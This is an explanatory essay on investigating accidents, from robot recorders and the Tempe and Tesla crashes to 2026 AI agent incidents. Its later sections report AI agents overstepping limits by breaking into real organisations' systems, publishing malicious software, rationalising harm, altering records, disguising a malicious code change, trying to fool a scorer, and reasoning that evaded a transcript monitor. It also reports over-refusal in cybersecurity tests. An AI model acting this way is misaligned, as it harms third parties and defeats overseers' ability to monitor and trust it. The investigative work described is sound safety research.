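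Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls while reaching into a high cupboard, and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. Data from the recorder show that the robot had kept losing its connection to the hub linking it to the sensors in her flat, and that its own sensors were producing errors. In an interview, the cleaner says she had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required. The disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, which explains the errors.

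The disinfectant was not decisive under the why-because test, because the robot could not have raised the alarm without the hub even if its sensors had worked. The investigators therefore put a backup connection first in their recommendations and advice to the cleaner last.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

The same researchers have tried out the procedure by staging accidents with real robots, as part of a British project called RoboTIPS. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms to help with lifting. Once a second, its recorder stored six values for each arm: the electrical activity in the biceps and in the triceps, the signal that activated the elbow motor, and the elbow's position, torque and temperature.

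Volunteers played warehouse staff. Paul wore an exoskeleton to lift boxes on to shelves while Mike supervised. The two argued and scuffled, and Mike fell and hurt his back. Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, which Paul denied. Paul then went back to work against his manager's advice, without waiting for another supervisor. A box fell on his face, and a colleague found him unconscious. Paul later said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, so he could not raise his hands to protect himself. His manager thought Paul was still upset and had made a wrong movement.

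The volunteer who played Paul knew the whole plot, but the others knew only their own parts, so they first saw the accident as it happened. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed Paul, Mike, the other staff, the paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer, and then read the recorder's data.

The data supported Paul's account of the fall over his manager's. All the values dropped to zero when he fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power while he was lifting. They were right, since the organisers had planned a power cut. For safety, though, the organisers disconnected the power when the volunteer was not moving a box.

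A row of zeros can also mean that the recorder has failed. The investigators had other evidence of a power cut, because Paul said the machine had stopped responding and the paramedic found it too stiff to move his arm. After discussing the problem with the investigators, Winfield and colleagues proposed that the recorder also store a regular "heartbeat", an entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

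The data were much less useful for explaining the scuffle. They contained no sign that the exoskeleton's arms had moved at the time, which suggests that Paul may not have pushed Mike. But a fault that day had prevented the recorder from storing the muscle readings, and the investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The missing readings might not have settled the matter. Paul claimed that Mike had been trying to throw him off balance, so tense muscles could have meant either that Paul was pushing Mike or that he was bracing himself.

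The investigators made four recommendations:

1. Co-workers should always keep a minimum safe distance from the person wearing the exoskeleton.
2. Staff should have to obey a senior manager who tells them to stop work or wait for a supervisor.
3. The exoskeleton should have a fail-safe so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails.
4. An alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

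Only the fail-safe follows from the power loss that the recorder revealed. The rules for staff came from the witnesses' accounts, and the alarm from the gap in the data.

The trial shows that investigators can use a recorder like this one, but it is weak evidence that they need one. The researchers staged the accident once, with one team of two investigators, and nobody investigated it without the data. A team with only the interviews might have guessed from Paul's account and the stiff arm that the power had failed. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also helped write the procedure. This exoskeleton mostly follows its wearer's muscles, so the trial could not test how well a recorder explains a robot's own decisions.

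Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found some of the data hard to interpret. They wanted a tool to plot or replay the data. Designers must provide such a tool to meet the highest level of transparency for investigators in IEEE 7001.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data and, at the board's request, a playback of the moments before the crash. From these, investigators built a timeline, which in shortened form is:

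| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to go | What the car or its operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere or along the next lane | |
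| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Car began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator took the wheel |

At the two-second interval in the 2022 draft standard, a recorder would have stored at most three records in this time.

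The log shows that the software kept going back to predicting that the woman would stay where she was. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip because the software was working as programmed.

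Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. At 43 mph, a car needs about 27 metres to stop at the maximum braking Uber allowed. The logged speeds imply that this car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. The design did not let the car brake hard just to make the impact less severe, so the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

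Unlike in Winikoff's imaginary crash, some of the car's rules were themselves at fault.

The investigators also considered whether a different braking system or newer software would have prevented the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, a later version of its software, which stored objects' earlier positions, braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and prevented the crash.

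Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### From the operator to the company

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer just before the crash. The tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. In-car video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for about five of the last six seconds. The camera did not capture what she was looking at, but records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been streaming on her account throughout the trip.

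The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also examined why the car's safety had come to depend on one person's attention. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber's test group had no safety division. It trained operators to handle people crossing outside crosswalks, which they encountered regularly, but did not design the software to expect such crossings. Investigators learned most of this from interviews and company documents.

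The board concluded that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed to the crash, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It recommended that the federal regulator require and evaluate safety reports from companies that test automated cars. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plans for managing risk before allowing tests.

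The NTSB described long periods of distraction like the operator's as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. This kind of overtrust follows routine use, so researchers cannot observe it in single-session experiments.

### Who held Tesla's crash data

Uber gave its data to an agency that doesn't assign fault. In a lawsuit, a company may have to pay damages because of its own data, and it may be the only one that knows where the data are.

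On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

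Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected, to Tesla's servers, then automatically marked its own copy for deletion. A Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre to have the data read, and a technician there told him that the data were corrupted.

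For years, Tesla said it didn't have the snapshot. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Staff can normally find a car's snapshot by searching for the identification number of its Autopilot computer or of the trip, according to Tesla's account in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025).

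In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because this could have started a software update and destroyed the evidence. He worked from a copy of the computer's contents instead and found the key data within minutes.

The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead, a distance it would cover in about 1.3 seconds at 62 mph. It had planned a path through Angulo's parked truck, where the couple were standing. Tesla's lawyer argued that the snapshot proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both statements may be true, and the data could not show how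 much responsibility Tesla should bear for a driver who wasn't looking.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had failed to produce the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving them. In February 2026, Insurance Journal reported that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026, when the Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla.

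The car had recorded the crash and sent the data to Tesla within moments, yet the plaintiffs did not see the data for more than five years. A standard format like the one Winfield and colleagues drafted might have let the police read the car's copy without Tesla's help. But a standard format is not enough if a manufacturer can delete that copy automatically and holds the only other one. Someone independent also has to hold a copy or have the right to demand one. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it if the same accident happened today.

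Safety investigators also depend on manufacturers. Waymo, for instance, is a party to the NTSB's investigation of a recent collision in which one of its automated cars struck a student. In Tempe, the board could check some of the data Uber supplied against the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had separately recorded the car's movements. The two sets of data were consistent.

### Logs, witnesses and the machine's own account

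A working recorder can show by itself when a machine lost power, what its software detected and whether anyone touched the controls. Video can mislead, although it seems even easier to interpret. In the footage from the Tempe car, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if nobody could have seen her in time. Four days after the crash, police returned to the road at the same time of night, and an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from about 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

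The investigators in the exoskeleton trial later thought they should have read the data before the interviews to ask better questions. But they also saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

The machines' own explanations played almost no part in these investigations. Webb and colleagues had planned to give the RoboTIPS recorder a program that would answer questions in ordinary language, though they warned against taking a robot's account at face value. The investigators in the exoskeleton trial worked from the raw data. In Tempe, the car's only message to the operator in the final seconds was an alert a fifth of a second before impact. In the invented accident, Rose's robot did ask aloud for help with its lost connection. Rose probably didn't understand, so the investigators recommended that the robot alert a maintenance engineer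 instead.

A program like the why-button could have answered some of the questions about Tempe. If an investigator had asked why the car didn't brake, it could have reported the software's one-second delay. It could have explained why Uber chose that delay only if an engineer had stored the reason, and nothing in the car could have explained why Uber removed the second operator.

The log also could not show why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. The NTSB gave general reasons, such as the difficulty of identifying objects and a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers would have had to rerun the software on altered sensor data, as Winikoff suggested, to find out which details caused the error.

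## How AI agent incidents were explained in 2026

The Tempe car's log contained no reasons, so investigators had to work them out from its rules and design. An AI agent usually writes reasons in its chain of thought, so investigators start with an explanation and have to decide whether to believe it. In the summer of 2026, agents from two leading developers broke into real computer systems during tests, and in both cases the early explanations needed correcting.

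### What an agent's record contains

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "log" for any record that an AI system generates in use. An agent's log can include:

- inputs, such as instructions and messages from users
- outputs, including the agent's replies, its chain of thought and its tool calls (requests to run a command, open a web page or use another program)
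- the results that the tools returned
- details such as times and error codes

This record is roughly what the ethical black box would store for a robot, but with much fuller reasons. An investigator can use it to follow a run step by step, including what the agent read, what it planned, what it did and the results it got back.

An agent's log can correct a mistaken explanation of its behavior. Dubois and colleagues tested models on cybersecurity puzzles and got unexpectedly low scores, which could have meant that the models lacked the skill. The logs showed that some agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these refusals, because the models phrased them in many different ways.

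Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out the agent's chain of thought, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The paper also argues that logs aren't enough for investigators. A log may show that an agent misunderstood a request or read a web page containing malicious instructions, but finding a fault in the agent's training requires documents about the system and access to it. Even with both, the cause may be unclear. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

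### What different investigators can conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigations by how much of the system the investigator can reach. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Three parties investigate:

| Access | Investigator | What they can examine | What they might establish |
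|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | The model's internal workings and training data | Whether someone had tampered with the training data |
| Grey-box | The financial firm | Logs, prompts, tool calls and the documents the assistant consulted | Whether a corrupted document or a planted instruction led to the advice |
| Black-box | A regulator | Inputs and outputs | That the advice was harmful, with only a tentative account of why |

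("Black-box" here has its machine-learning sense and has nothing to do with recorders.)

Some evidence also disappears quickly, because few systems save a model's internal activity or the exact text it was processing when it made a decision. If the developer has since updated the model without announcing it, a regulator may unknowingly test the wrong version.

### Checking an agent's account against separate logs

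An agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a way to check it. At each step, the agent fills in a form with its reason for the action, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. Recording reasons as the agent acts is useful because identical actions can have different reasons. An agent diagnosing a database failure might test a network connection because it is working through a list, or because an error message pointed there.

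While the agent fills in forms to give its account of what it did, three programs that it cannot alter record its tool calls, commands and file changes. A fourth program then compares the forms with these logs and gives the account a score from 0 to 1. The agent may have invented an action that appears only in its account, or hidden one that appears only in the logs. In a system that Vispute and Kadam were running, an agent reported searching for data in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

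The comparison can verify what an agent did but not why. If an agent reports that it searched Ashburn because the fault was probably there, the logs can confirm that it searched Ashburn but not that this was its reason. The logs can still expose some false reasons, such as when an agent says it was ruling out a particular fault but ran no test for it. Vispute and Kadam are still testing the method on different kinds of work.

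Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done in the incidents there. The main dispute was whether the models had believed their own reasons for doing it, and even a perfect score would not have settled that.

### Anthropic's two diagnoses

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system and retrieving secret information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

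In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was the models' chain of thought, in which they regularly called the internet simulated.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such a strong claim based "solely on what Claude said it believed". After further tests, it blamed both the configuration error and two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could do harm.

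The two diagnoses require different remedies. If the models had made an honest mistake, secure test environments would solve most of the problem. But if they tend to explain away signs of danger, they could do so again wherever another safeguard fails.

The company had also found a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The four incidents had the same kind of configuration error in common, but the models gave different reasons for carrying on:

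| Model | How its reasoning described the targets | What the model did about doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Briefly considered that they might be real, then dismissed the idea |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Ran tests and drew the wrong conclusion, but stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Almost never questioned whether it had permission |
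| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command did not work |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic's researchers used four methods to examine the first three incidents in depth.

### Reading the reasoning

The researchers mainly read the chain of thought that preceded each of Mythos 5's almost 1,900 actions. At one point, the model wrote that there were signs of the real internet. Before its next action, it wrote that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, but that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When real security companies' scanners later installed its software, it described them as part of a realistic simulation.

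To test whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of actions. It treated the evidence as simulated for 72 per cent and did not address whether it was real for the remaining 27 per cent.

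These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that the original model did not have to answer. But this explains little of the gap, because even among the actions where the original reasoning included a position on whether the evidence was real, that position was "real" less than 2 per cent of the time.

A better objection is that the copies saw the outputs without the instructions, which stated that there was no internet access. Those instructions gave Mythos 5 a reason to discount realistic outputs, so some of what Anthropic calls bias may have been a reasonable use of false information. But Mythos 5 should have started to doubt the instructions as evidence against them accumulated, and it seems to have become more certain of them instead.

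The internal research model spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. During that stretch, it labelled 31 per cent of the evidence as real, while a separate copy of the model gave that label to 66 per cent of the same evidence. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model wrongly concluded 75 per cent of the time that it was in a simulation.

The main limit of this method is that models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, as the hint test showed. A model may repeat "this is a simulation" in its chain of thought, but that does not establish that it would have stopped if it had believed the situation was real.

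### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also simulated interrupting the model during its work by cutting the transcript off at chosen points, inserting a question from a human and letting the model answer.

Mythos 5 was asked at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing malicious software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure had fallen to around 15 per cent by about action 250, and was close to zero by the time it published the software. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knowingly accepted a risk of harm at the start and that its later reasoning became biased.

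The system twice replaced the model's earlier text with a shorter summary to save space. After the second summary, the model acknowledged possible harm in about 40 per cent of its answers, up from almost none. This fits the idea that the model's own accumulated text had been keeping it from raising doubts, though nobody designed the summaries to test that.

Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers. It acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time when asked normally and 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it retracted the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7 per cent it stopped or scaled down its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called that figure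 "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

The method's most serious weakness is that the wording of a question can change the answer. Opus 4.7 claimed to have authorisation for its attack in 75 per cent of its answers. When the researchers then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. The follow-up may have led the model to consider something it had overlooked, or shown it which answer the researchers wanted.

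The same doubt applies to the internal research model, which always admitted at least some bias when asked. The question described how the model had explained away inconvenient evidence, so a model that tends to agree might have admitted bias whether or not it was biased. But asking about bias does not make every model admit it, since Mythos 5 did so only about 23 per cent of the time at a key point in its own transcript.

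### Changing the evidence

Reading and questioning both depend on the model's account of itself. In resampling, researchers instead rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence it sees, and observe whether it acts differently. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to continue.

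Anthropic tested the effect of adding signs that the target was a real system, rerunning the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. With the original evidence, about 11 per cent of reruns included reasoning that the target might be real. With the added signs, this rose to 88 per cent. But the model continued to act outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns in both cases, with no significant difference. In one rerun, its reasoning included both the observation that the repository looked real or was a very complete simulation and the decision to proceed regardless.

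When the researchers added a line saying unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the software by its original route. In 22 per cent of reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

This contrary result means that the July diagnosis was partly right. Whether the target was real affected what the model did, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt. The 88 per cent figure counts statements that the target *might* be real, and a model could write that while still thinking it unlikely. Both results make sense if Mythos 5 carried on as long as it could find some way to call its target simulated. That would still be dangerous, because an agent that might be attacking a real company should stop without waiting to be certain that the company is real.

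Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation. It already described its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. What mattered was permission:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

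Nearly all the actions after the notice only read information. An investigator who assumed that all the models had made the same mistake would have missed this difference and might have tried to correct Opus 4.7 by teaching it to recognise real websites.

A reminder of the rules worked best when it was the most recent message. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when it had just been told that only the named systems were in scope, 40 per cent of the time when that message came three turns earlier, and never without it. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it momentum to continue, and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it examined in depth.

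Resampling can also show that an outcome was a matter of luck. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but when the researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions at a time, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The decision therefore looks more reassuring in the transcript than it should. If each further ten actions had carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach an even chance, but if the decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

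The edited transcripts cannot reproduce the original conditions exactly, and for longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the tools' responses. The reruns also begin partway through, so a model may just be continuing the bad behaviour already in the transcript. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that started from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But whenever the models did serious harm, they described the systems or people involved as fake in their reasoning, this time correctly. A simulation cannot easily show what a model would do if it had no reason to think it was in a simulation.

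### Looking inside the model

The fourth method examines a model's activations, the numbers inside its network as it processes text. The main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language and then uses that paragraph to rebuild the activations as closely as possible. Researchers can read the paragraph as a description of what the activations contain, but it can include fabricated details.

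The researchers looked at 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19 per cent), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. For example, the reasoning might mention a simulated payment page while the tool's description mentioned a real one.

The 19 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would describe a system as real when it was simulated. A different tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, provided a little more support. When the model called its environment simulated, activations associated with words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in the text, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar passages.

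The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. For 103 of them (4 per cent), the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoder may only have been describing the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. The company calls these results weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, and inconclusive on their own.

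### Which evidence to trust

Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It considers the results of resampling and interpretability tools more sensitive to technical details and more open to interpretation.

This ranking is surprising, because the chain of thought misled the company in July. Experienced researchers are less likely to misread a model's account, but the account may still be false. The best reasons for changing the diagnosis came from comparisons, such as the copies that saw the evidence in isolation and the reruns with edited evidence. Anthropic partly recognises this. It used language models to classify most of the results, and is most confident in those that compare the same classifier's output under different conditions.

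The chain of thought also misled an automated monitor that reads transcripts after the event. When the company tested whether this monitor would have caught the incidents, it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results. The reasoning helped with the internal research model, whose incident the monitor would probably have missed if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Overseers might do better to run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate cases where the results differ.

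None of the four methods explains why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. To find out, Anthropic examined the model's training, which requires white-box access. It found no single cause, but it now regrets releasing a version trained without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. Anthropic had also trained a version with some of those tasks, but chose the one without them partly because employees found it more usable.

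The company later went back to a partly trained version of the model and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version's reasoning averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that more training of this kind reduces biased reasoning, but it does not establish that the training would have prevented the incident.

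### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commentators first thought the agents wanted the test's answers. For example, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on 30 July that a model had broken in "to try and get the solutions".

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) gives a different motive. It concludes that the main aim of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

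Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. They had already found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Nobody could have discovered this false belief from the break-in alone.

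The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping the answers out of reach. METR also points to the impossible tasks, which the test's creators estimate make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total.

The earlier account had some basis, however. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not check these classifications closely and considered the two motives hard to separate.

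METR's access was also narrower than Anthropic's to its own models. OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so METR could not ask it follow-up questions or resample it. The account of the agents' motives therefore relies heavily on what they wrote, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic. But the agents' actions support it too. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that they could learn how the scorer worked and tell the others. An agent's willingness to fail its own task is better evidence of its motive than what it writes in its chain of thought.

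Having more transcripts made it possible to trace many more of the messages about the attack. METR started with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285. OpenAI checked a sample of the messages and could trace only about a quarter of them to agents in that set. With the final 1,300 transcripts, METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The agents had altered some of the records.

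No team could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). So METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect they missed other errors.

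The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that reported this did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second AI analyst thought the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because the other agents had approved the change. METR warned that its report may therefore be too charitable to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack as well as analysing it, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though METR noticed no specific case.

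OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from the report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so METR could not look for the kind of cause that Anthropic found in its own training decisions.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic announced in September that the investigation would initially last eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December 2026, so the September diagnosis is still Anthropic's assessment of its own models.
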